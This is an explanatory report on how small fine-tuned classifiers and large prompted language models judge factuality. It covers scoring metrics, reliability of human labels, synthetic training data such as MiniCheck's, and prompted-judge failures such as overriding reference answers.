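# Small fine-tuned classifiers and large prompted models as judges of factuality

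## What does a judge of factuality do, and how is it scored?

Language models produce fluent text that is sometimes false. Much of what researchers know about how often this happens comes from having other language models grade the answers. A *judge* is any model that evaluates another model's output. A judge of factuality checks whether the output's statements are true, or whether a particular document supports them. Developers train some judges, mostly small ones, specifically for this task. Other judges are large general-purpose models that follow written instructions and usually cost more to run. Different judges can give different measurements of how truthful a model is.

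People can do this grading too, and they do for small jobs, but large jobs are expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked commercial chatbots for short biographies and split each one into atomic facts, which are short statements that carry one piece of information. (This report uses *claim* for whatever unit a judge checks, whether a sentence or a single fact.) Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Biographies of roughly 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so checking the 6,500 biographies that the team later graded automatically would have cost about $26,000.

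More careful checking costs much more. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid three professional annotators to check 1,952 claims from 170 model answers to questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. The work took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim. At 11.3 claims per answer, that is about $85 per answer, or around $550,000 for 6,500 answers. Min and colleagues paid less because they mostly used one annotator and one source, Wikipedia, while each of the Japanese annotators had up to ten web pages to inspect for every claim.

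Longer answers require more checking. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that long-form responses usually contain hundreds of atomic facts, each of which needs a rewrite so that it stands alone, a relevance check, a search query, a search and a verdict. Using a model instead of human annotators saves their wages, but the model still has to check every fact. *MiniCheck* (2024) calculates that checking one of those short biographies against five documents per fact takes 130 to 205 separate checks, so the price of a single check matters a great deal.

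### Three grading tasks

"Is this factual?" can mean quite different things depending on what the judge has in front of it.

With no source, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. One question in the Japanese benchmark asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered that it normally incurs a fee, which is false, and the judge has to recognize the error without a document to check. This tests *truthfulness*, which is whether a claim is true of the world, whatever any document says. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they tie each label to a reference date, which they can include in the judge's instructions.

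A test of *grounded factuality* checks whether a supplied document supports a claim. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview about airline delays. According to a model's summary, some airlines consider both weather and labor problems outside their control, "but experts disagree." In the interview, the critic of the airlines accepts that weather is outside their control ("Weather, I understand") and disputes only the labor problems. The document therefore does not support the claim that experts disagree with the airlines about weather, even if experts elsewhere do.

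The remaining task is comparison with a reference answer. For example, one question in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, asks where Narita airport is, and the reference answer is "Tokyo, Japan". A judge should accept "It's one of the airports serving Tokyo" and reject "Osaka". It only has to recognize whether two wordings mean the same thing, so it doesn't need its own view about airports. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) points out that simple text matching handles wordy chatbot answers badly. The paper uses TriviaQA because people seldom disagree about such comparisons.

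In practice, the tasks overlap. When a search engine fetches a page for the judge, the judge checks whether the page supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues deliberately measure support. They argue that truthfulness should be relative to a source that users trust, so their score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports. This gives annotators something definite to check, but the source's mistakes can affect the score. In a sample of 30 facts that annotators had marked unsupported, the team traced one to an error in Wikipedia.

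Claims that the document never mentions are also awkward to label. *MiniCheck* labels them "unsupported", as it does claims that the document contradicts. Niwa and colleagues use separate labels, "not enough information" for unmentioned claims and "refuted" for contradicted ones. Under the two-label scheme, a true claim counts as a failure if the document doesn't mention it, which is reasonable when the task is to summarize the document but misleading when it is to find falsehoods.

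### Three kinds of judge

A *fine-tuned grader* is a model that developers have trained on labelled examples to give one kind of verdict. It usually has 0.1 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). *MiniCheck* describes a typical grader, which takes a document and a claim and returns a number. If the number is above a *threshold*, 0.5 by default, the claim counts as supported; otherwise it does not. The grader works without written instructions and has no other use.

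A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that grades by following written instructions, with no training for the task. The same model can grade politeness or spelling if it is given different instructions. The instructions can be short. Niwa and colleagues tell the model that it is a fact-checker, define the three labels, and ask for exactly one of them on a single line without explanation. Giving the model only instructions is called *zero-shot* prompting, and adding a few worked examples makes it *few-shot*.

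A *decision model*, a recent development, takes written instructions as a prompted judge does, but returns only probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the company TypeSafe AI's decision model, Jev, in September 2026, and other developers soon released models with the same interface. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) explains that each question can ask for a yes or no, a choice among named options, or a score on an ordered scale. The model answers all the questions in parallel. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) contrasts decision models, which are given their labels at the time of use, with older classifiers such as BERT, a 2018 language model that needs training for each new set of labels.

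### Scoring a judge

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A judge flags 80 of the false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones as false. It therefore makes 20 *misses* (false claims it accepts as true) and 90 *false alarms* (true claims it flags as false).

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. A judge that never flags anything would score higher, at 90%, because it would be right about all 900 true claims.

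*Balanced accuracy* closes this loophole by scoring the two groups of claims separately and averaging the results:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{false claims flagged}}{\text{all false claims}} + \frac{\text{true claims passed}}{\text{all true claims}}\right)$$

The working judge gets 80% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones right, which averages to 85%. The idle one gets 0% and 100%, which averages to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Grounded checking uses the same formula, with "unsupported" and "supported" in place of "false" and "true".

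*Cohen's kappa* starts from raw agreement and subtracts what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marks claims false. The judge flags 17% of claims, and 10% are labeled false. By chance, both would mark 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of claims false and 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7% true, so $p_e$ is 0.764. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that flags nothing gets exactly 0.

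*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is the share of claims given that label by the judge that deserved it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it. For the label "false", precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%, and recall is 80%, so F1 is 0.59. For "true", F1 is 0.94, which makes macro F1 0.76.

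| | Judge that flags 170 claims | Judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0 |

Macro F1 extends easily to three labels. In the experiments of Niwa and colleagues, where random guessing would score 0.313, six prompted judges scored between 0.444 and 0.600 with the claim alone and between 0.691 and 0.770 when they also had the deciding passage. A judge's score therefore depends heavily on which grading task it is given. Macro F1's weakness is that a label with very few examples counts as much as a common one. For one subset with only eight refuted claims, Niwa and colleagues reported accuracy instead of macro F1.

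In the example, more than half of the judge's flags are false alarms, although it passes 90% of true claims. Anyone using the judge to estimate how often the graded model is wrong would get 17%, when the true rate is 10%. The share of false alarms among flags and the 17% estimate would both change with the share of false claims in the test set, even if the judge stayed just as good at telling true claims from false ones.

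Thakur and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and found that some which agreed with people on over 90% of verdicts still gave models overall scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. Newer judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a test of which of two chatbot answers is better, and raw agreement exceeded kappa by at least 33 points for all of them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study whose data gave a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

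When one label is very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), two annotators screened 400 questions for ambiguity and agreed on 393, yet their kappa was 0.453 because almost no question was ambiguous. Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi, which pools the two raters' label frequencies before computing chance agreement. Kappa uses each rater's own frequencies, so it doesn't fully penalize a judge for flagging far more than people do, which a test should catch. In the worked example, kappa and pi are both about 0.53.

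All of these measures use only the final verdict. *Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a judge attaches 90% to a hundred verdicts and 80 are correct, it is overconfident by ten points. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, groups verdicts by stated probability and averages the gaps, giving bigger groups more weight. Calibration matters most when software acts on the probabilities, for example by sending doubtful cases to a person. *General Decision Models* (2026) notes that overstated probabilities do no harm if one only needs the most likely label, but they distort anything that averages the probabilities or applies a threshold to them. Good calibration alone is of little use, though, because a judge that gave every one of the 1,000 claims a 10% chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell true claims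 from false ones.

### Human labels as the yardstick

Every score above requires correct labels, and the claims in a new model answer have none until someone reads the evidence and labels them. Benchmark builders therefore collect human labels and score a judge by how well it agrees with them.

How much people agree depends on the task. On TriviaQA answers, the annotators of Thakur and colleagues matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two annotators who judged factual correctness agreed on 90.3% of 300 items, a kappa of 0.81. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of only 0.46 on a benchmark where people checked answers against documents. That figure is probably low partly because the benchmark's builders favored answers that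 looked least like the human-written ones. Agreement reached 94% in the relabelling check by Niwa and colleagues, but the extra annotators received the passage that had settled each original verdict, so the check did little to test whether they would have found the same evidence themselves.

Annotators disagree partly through carelessness and partly because their judgments differ. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which studies medical answers, acknowledges that its method can't distinguish a mistake made from fatigue from a difference of judgment. Asking annotators how sure they are helps a little. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement, measured by a coefficient called alpha, was 0.68 for claims where no annotator reported doubt and 0.38 for claims where at least one did. The paper suggests recording the spread of opinion alongside a single label.

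Errors in the labels limit how well any judge can score, and the limit can be surprisingly low. If annotators mislabeled 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones in the earlier set of 1,000, they would call 140 claims false, 45 of them wrongly. A perfect judge would agree with them on 95% of claims, but its balanced accuracy would be about 84%, slightly lower than the imperfect judge's score against correct labels. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) suggests that disagreement among annotators may partly explain why its own best judge also reached only 84%. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people who reviewed cases where a model disagreed with the original label mostly agreed with the model.

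Evaluations commonly use agreement between human annotators as the bar for a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of annotators and called a judge human-like if its own kappa fell within the human range. Four of the 54 judges scored above that range. A judge can match the consensus more consistently than any single annotator without being right more often, so these scores don't show better-than-human fact-checking. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) also warn in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and models may agree because similar biases affect both. If the annotators had all believed that Japanese ambulances charge a fee, a judge that gave the same wrong verdict would have received full marks on that claim. Niwa and colleagues guard against this by making annotators quote the passage behind every verdict of "refuted" and nearly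 every verdict of "supported".

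## How is a small fine-tuned grader built?

Developers rarely train a grader from scratch. They start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned much about language by predicting missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of the verdict they want. Finished graders work in much the same way, so they usually differ most in where their examples came from. The examples can come from people who grade answers, existing datasets about whether one sentence implies another, or a larger language model that writes them on request.

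### From a score to a verdict

Some graders have an extra final layer that computes the score for a document and claim. Others generate text, and their score is the probability of one particular next word. For example, *MiniCheck* describes an older 11-billion-parameter grader that outputs "1" for supported claims and "0" for the rest, and its score is the probability of "1".

Fine-tuning usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

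$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a claim is supported, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

After training, developers set a threshold, the score below which the grader flags a claim. Raising it makes the grader flag more claims, so it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. *MiniCheck* puts the threshold at the midpoint of the grader's range. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, instead chose a separate threshold for each test dataset, using labeled examples from that dataset. This improves accuracy, but it can't be done for new texts without labels. On the ten datasets in *MiniCheck*, switching from tuned thresholds to the default lowered the balanced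 accuracy of one version of SummaC by 9.2 points and that of the largest MiniCheck model by only 0.4. If developers tuned the threshold, the published accuracy can therefore overstate how well the grader will work for a new user.

Small models also have trouble with long documents. *MiniCheck* cuts each document into chunks (about 500 words each for its largest model), scores the claim against every chunk and keeps the highest score, so a claim passes if any single chunk supports it. When the evidence is split between chunks, the grader never scores the claim against all of it at once.

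### Training on human verdicts

The most direct approach is to train on answers that people have already graded. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a grader called GPT-judge this way for *TruthfulQA*, their benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-judge takes the question and a model's answer as input, but no document, so it grades truthfulness rather than grounded factuality.

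GPT-judge, the grader that Lin and colleagues built for the TruthfulQA benchmark, is a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. Each training example has a question, an answer and a label of "true" or "false". About 6,900 of the answers are true and false reference answers that the researchers wrote for the benchmark. About 15,500 more came from the language models being tested, and the researchers graded these themselves. GPT-judge's score for an answer is the probability it gives to the word "yes". The researchers trained a second grader the same way to check whether answers were informative, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would count as perfectly truthful.

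allenai, the Allen Institute for AI's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers an open replacement based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, since OpenAI has withdrawn the original's base model. Its input is simply the question, the answer and the word "True:", which the model completes with "yes" or "no".

Lin and colleagues tested how well GPT-judge grades unfamiliar models by leaving one model family at a time out of its training and having it grade that family's answers. Their main text reports an accuracy of 90–96%, but the full results range from 80%, for GPT-3 prompted to answer as if in a blog post, to 96%, for the largest GPT-3 with the standard prompt.

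Most of the answers were false, so these figures should be compared with a baseline. Labeling every answer false would have been right for 80% of the answers from the largest GPT-3 model, so the judge improved on that baseline by about 16 points. On answers from a human participant, GPT-judge was right 89.5% of the time, but 94% of those answers were true, so labeling every answer true would have been more accurate.

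All of these tests also used questions from the judge's training data, paired with different answers. Lin and colleagues did this deliberately, since they only wanted to grade TruthfulQA. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the judge grades answers to other questions, and allenai warns that its own version may fail on them. GPT-judge may have learned which answers to these 817 questions are acceptable without learning much about how to recognize falsehoods in general.

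GPT-judge certainly learns its annotators' conventions. Lin and colleagues gave each answer one of 13 descriptions, each with a fixed truth score, and counted scores of 0.5 or more as true. "I have no comment" scores 1.0, as does a tautology, such as answering that if you smash a mirror, you smash a mirror. A self-contradictory answer scores 0.49 and counts as false. Answering "No" when asked why veins look blue scores 0.5 because the answer has no truth value, so it counts as true. Claims that hold only within a belief system, such as astrology, count as false.

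Fixed rules like these make grading more consistent, but another team could reasonably have chosen different rules, and a grader trained on that team's labels would give different verdicts. Lin and colleagues estimate, based on checks by two outside researchers, that people who read their instructions would still disagree with them on 2–6% of questions.

The judge also depends on the kinds of answers its annotators saw. Long answers were rare in the training set, and GPT-judge does poorly on them. For example, a person correctly explained that Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station but that the station's trajectory makes everything inside feel weightless, and GPT-judge marked the explanation as false.

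### Training on textual entailment

Collecting thousands of human verdicts is expensive, but researchers already had large datasets for a closely related task. In *textual entailment*, also known as natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Suppose the premise is that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. This entails that at least three people are on the dock, contradicts the statement that she isn't taking money for her sticks, and is neutral about whether she sells them to provide for her family, which might or might not be true. For a grader, the document is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis.

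Just giving an entailment model a whole document and a whole summary works badly, because most of these datasets consist of single sentences. In an example from Laban and colleagues, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. Their solution, SummaC, compares every document sentence with every summary sentence. The example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, and each number is the probability that the first entails the second:

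| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column, which is the best support that any document sentence gives to that summary sentence. Here the highest numbers are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their average, 0.67, is the final score. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985.

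The average can hide an error in a longer summary. If nine sentences scored 0.98 and one scored 0.04, the summary would score 0.89 despite containing the same mistake. Scoring one claim at a time avoids this. Another problem is that when a claim combines information from two document sentences, neither sentence alone may entail it.

The more elaborate version uses all the numbers in a column instead of just the highest. It sorts them into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin from 10,000 artificial examples, in which some of the summaries were corrupted by simple rules, such as negating a sentence. On the six datasets that Laban and colleagues used, its balanced accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 61.3% for an entailment model that read whole documents. But it lost 9.2 points without tuned thresholds, so some of its advantage probably depends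 on having labels from the target dataset.

AlignScore (2023) extends the approach with much more data. According to *MiniCheck*, it fine-tunes RoBERTa, a pretrained model with 355 million parameters, on 4.7 million examples from entailment, question answering, fact verification and summarization. SummaC's entailment model has 60 million parameters and about 371,000 training examples. AlignScore compares each claim with chunks of about 350 words instead of single sentences, so it can combine evidence from neighboring sentences. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) applies a threshold to scores from compact, ready-made entailment models without fine-tuning them further.

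All of these graders can inherit flaws from the entailment data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, and about 53% of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Without the premise, it should have done no better than guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

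The clues came from shortcuts that the paid writers took. To write a contradiction, they often added "no", "nobody" or "never". To write an entailed sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral sentences tended to be longer because the writers added a purpose or a cause. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

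Models that did read the premise relied on these clues too. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 86.5% overall, but 72.7% on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Those models are old, but the problem persists. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only model to show how much a model can guess without the premise.

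A grader with this bias might flag a claim for containing "never", regardless of what is in the document. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found something similar in MiniCheck, which was trained partly on entailment data. Rewording a summary with extra negations often lowered its score even when the meaning stayed the same. For example, one sentence said that a writer mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said the writer did not realize the test was not on that day. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't trace this to the training data, so entailment artifacts are only a plausible explanation.

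### Training on examples written by a larger model

Entailment examples are also mostly simpler than what chatbots write. A sentence from a chatbot often contains several facts, and the evidence for each may be scattered across a document. *MiniCheck* (2024) therefore used two procedures to write examples with these difficulties, with help from GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available.

**Claim to document.** The first procedure is to take a human-written claim and invent documents for it. The developers used roughly 400 claims from Wikipedia. One is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan in Mexico were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000.

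1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its facts. Here there are two: over 5,000 members of the caravan were at the stadium, and the stadium holds 3,000.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence reports that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other that renovations doubled its capacity. For the crowd, one gives the size of the caravan and the other places its members in the stadium.
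3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all four sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. The article never mentions 3,000, so a grader has to work it out. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the article again with one sentence left out. Without the renovations, for example, a reader would know only that the stadium once held 1,500 people. The document no longer supports the capacity, so it doesn't support the whole claim either.
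5. The developers pair each document with the full claim and with smaller claims made from some of its facts. With two facts, there are three possible claims.

*MiniCheck* shows four documents for this claim, which give twelve labeled examples:

| Document | Full claim | Over 5,000 people at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
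| Caravan's size left out | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Renovations left out | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Old capacity left out | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

Each claim appears with both labels, and so do three of the four documents. This makes shortcuts like those in the entailment data much harder to learn, because a claim's wording doesn't determine its label. But the wording still gives some clues. In the table, only one of the four documents supports the full claim, while three support the claim about the crowd. Someone who saw only the claims could get eight of the twelve labels right by guessing the more common label for each. Claims with more facts are more likely to be unsupported, so a grader could learn to distrust them without checking the document.

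Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove support for the claim, since the remaining sentences may still imply the missing fact. GPT-4 therefore rechecked the facts in each incomplete document. The claim still had support in 53% of cases, and the developers discarded those documents.

**Document to claim.** The second procedure starts with real documents, because invented articles may not resemble those a grader is used on in practice. The developers collected about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words and split each into three parts. GPT-4 summarized each part in one sentence of at most 15 words, which became the claim. The developers assumed that these short summaries were correct.

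They then deleted one sentence at a time from the part and asked GPT-4 whether what remained still supported each fact in the claim. If any fact had lost its support, they labeled the claim unsupported. They also tested each claim against the other two parts of the article, which sometimes give the same information in different words. For example, one claim was that film delays could cost cinemas $500 million in 2024. The part it summarized estimated the losses at perhaps $400 million for some films and $100 million for others. An earlier part gave a single estimate of $400 million to $600 million, and GPT-4 accepted both parts as support.

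In both procedures, a claim is usually unsupported because its evidence is missing. Earlier synthetic datasets were mostly made by swapping names or negating sentences, which produces claims that contradict the document. *MiniCheck* argues that training on such specific errors may not carry over to newer language models, which make different mistakes.

Each procedure produced about 7,000 examples, for 14,000 in total. The developers added 21,000 entailment examples from the ANLI dataset, choosing ones that earlier entailment models had got wrong. They relabeled both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "unsupported". They fine-tuned DeBERTa (355 million parameters) and Flan-T5 (770 million) on all 35,000 examples. They also trained AlignScore's model further on just the 14,000 synthetic examples, less than 0.3% of the amount of data it had already been trained on. They put the examples based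 on real news articles last in training to keep the models from adapting too closely to invented documents.

Adding the small synthetic dataset to the entailment examples raised the Flan-T5 version's balanced accuracy on the developers' benchmark from 59.9% to 74.7%, roughly matching GPT-4. Synthetic data from simpler prompts, which asked GPT-4 to write or alter a whole document or summary at once, produced weaker graders. That comparison somewhat favors the full procedures because they also generated the test examples.

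The drawback of this approach is that the larger model's judgments become the small model's training labels. GPT-4 influences the labels most directly in the second procedure, where its judgments of the shortened articles decide them. In the first procedure, the labels depend mainly on which sentence is missing, and GPT-4 only checks small steps.

Three of the developers labeled 40 examples from each procedure by hand, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels 80% of the time for the first procedure and 78% for the second. The developers' individual labels from before they settled their disagreements matched 85% and 88% of the time on average. With so few examples, each of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

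Many of the disputed cases depended on interpretation. In one, the claim was that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the document mentioned only that they lived there after marrying. Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if GPT-4 consistently accepted reasonable guesses like this one, the small grader would learn to accept them too.

Later developers have changed the teacher, the topic or the size of the grader. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, made a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with the same numbers of synthetic and entailment examples, but used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to write the synthetic ones. *InFi-Check* (2026) uses several models to write its claims, to reduce the effect of any one model's biases, and links each sentence to the evidence for it.

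*FISCAL* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims. The resulting model was 15 points more accurate than the standard 7-billion-parameter version on claims from the same synthetic dataset (86.7% against 71.7%), but only 4 points more accurate on Fin-Fact, a separate financial dataset (62.6% against 58.6%). Much of what the model learned was apparently specific to the way *FISCAL* generates claims.

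A small grader can also learn from human labels combined with a larger model's reasoning. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write out its reasoning and a verdict for each of 30,400 human-labeled examples. They used these to train a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict. Its balanced accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 57.5% for a version trained to give the verdict alone. Both versions were trained on the development half of the benchmark that supplied the test, so they had already seen examples from the same sources.

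Rao and colleagues kept only the 24,100 examples on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. This filter removes some labeling mistakes, but it also removes cases where the annotators were right and GPT-4o-mini was wrong. Those cases could have trained the small model to avoid its teacher's errors.

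## How does a large prompted model reach a verdict?

GPT-judge's developers would have had to relabel answers and retrain it to change how it treats claims about astrology. With a prompted judge, they could rewrite a sentence of the instructions instead.

### From prompt to label

Here is a short prompt for testing grounded factuality, with an invented document and claim:

```
Decide whether the document supports the claim.

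A large model can be prompted to label a claim SUPPORTED if the document states or clearly implies every part of it, and UNSUPPORTED if the document contradicts or omits at least one part. The prompt restricts the model to using only the document, even if the document seems wrong.

Document: Millbrook Bridge reopened on May 4 after nine weeks of repairs to flood damage.
Claim: Millbrook Bridge closed in early March after a truck hit it.

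Explain your reasoning in two sentences. Then write SUPPORTED or
UNSUPPORTED on the last line.
```

The model receives all of this as one text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. A good judge would write that nine weeks before May 4 is early March, which fits the claim, but that the document mentions a flood and no truck. The model then computes the probabilities of the two labels from text that includes this reasoning, so "UNSUPPORTED" should be much more probable. A program then reads the verdict from the last line.

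If the prompt asked for the label first, the model would have to choose it before writing out the dates, and an explanation written afterwards couldn't change it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, because developers train them to.

Some judges write no explanation. In FActScore, Min and colleagues ended the prompt with "True or False?" and compared the model's probabilities for those two words. They couldn't get ChatGPT's probabilities, so they looked for either word in its reply.

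### Defining an error

Much of a longer prompt usually goes into defining the labels. One that other researchers have often reused is the grader for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one of three grades:

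- **Correct:** the answer contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference, even if it hedges with words like "I think".
- **Not attempted:** the answer doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

The few-shot prompt shows the grades for 14 sample answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, then adds rules for awkward cases. For example, if the reference answer is that a paper has 120k citations, 115k and 124k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "more than 50k" counts as not attempted.

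Detailed prompts can contain mistakes. To show that an answer may leave out the unit, one grading prompt gives an example with a reference height of 1.73 meters and accepts "1.75", which is wrong under the prompt's own rule for numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) ran the prompt on GPT-5-mini with the mistake still in it.

Other versions of the grader classify some answers differently. Under the original prompt, an answer that offers several possible pairs of names without settling on one is incorrect, but *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) counts such answers as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026) uses a zero-shot version with one sentence per grade and lists "incomplete" answers as incorrect. An answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child is "not attempted" under the original prompt and might well be "incorrect" under the *Cortex* version.

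Wei and colleagues read 100 answers with each grade and disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300. In a separate check of the questions, a third annotator answered 1,000 of them. The grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were right. The two results are compatible. If the other 944 answers were all right, as Wei and colleagues assume, the grader wrongly failed fewer than 2% of the right answers. Those 15 answers were still more than a quarter of the ones it marked incorrect, because the annotator made so few mistakes.

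### When the judge's own knowledge gets in the way

What a judge learned in training can affect its verdict even when the prompt contains a reference answer. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) gives an example from Mistral 7B, a small open model prompted as a judge. The question was which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The answer and the reference were both Hermann Müller, but the judge marked the answer false and incorrectly stated that Gustav Stresemann had signed the treaty.

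Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones, and wrote one candidate answer to match each original and one to match each replacement. The judge's job was to accept whichever candidate matched the reference it was given. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

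| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

In most of the errors, the judges rejected answers that matched the replacement reference. When the replacement was instead the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could follow the instructions as long as the reference didn't conflict with what they had learned.

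Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in more capable judges. Their results do show that larger models aren't reliably better, but the reasoning models did much better than the rest, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was less successful. On SciQ, it increased GPT-4o's accuracy loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements, though it reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. A 66-point loss leaves accuracy at 34% or less, well below guessing, so the judge must have accepted many answers that were true but didn't match the reference. This means it was largely grading truthfulness. Stricter instructions to follow the reference cut the loss from random replacements to 34.1 points, while adding worked examples made almost no difference.

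Some real references are wrong, though few are as absurd as a random replacement. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have errors, such as ambiguous wording or a second correct answer. A judge that overrides a bad reference may give a more accurate verdict, but the score then mixes two standards, the reference and the judge's own knowledge, and nobody can tell which one decided a particular verdict.

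The same tendency could cause errors when a judge checks a summary against a document. Suppose the document gives an outdated population figure and the summary gives the current one. The document doesn't support the summary, but a judge that relies on what it learned in training might pass it. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, so it is still unknown how often this happens with documents.

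### Judging from memory or with search results

To see how far a judge can get without a source, Min and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts from memory with its verdicts when they added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of facts in the biographies that people and each judge counted as supported:

| Writer of the biographies | Human annotators | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
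|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

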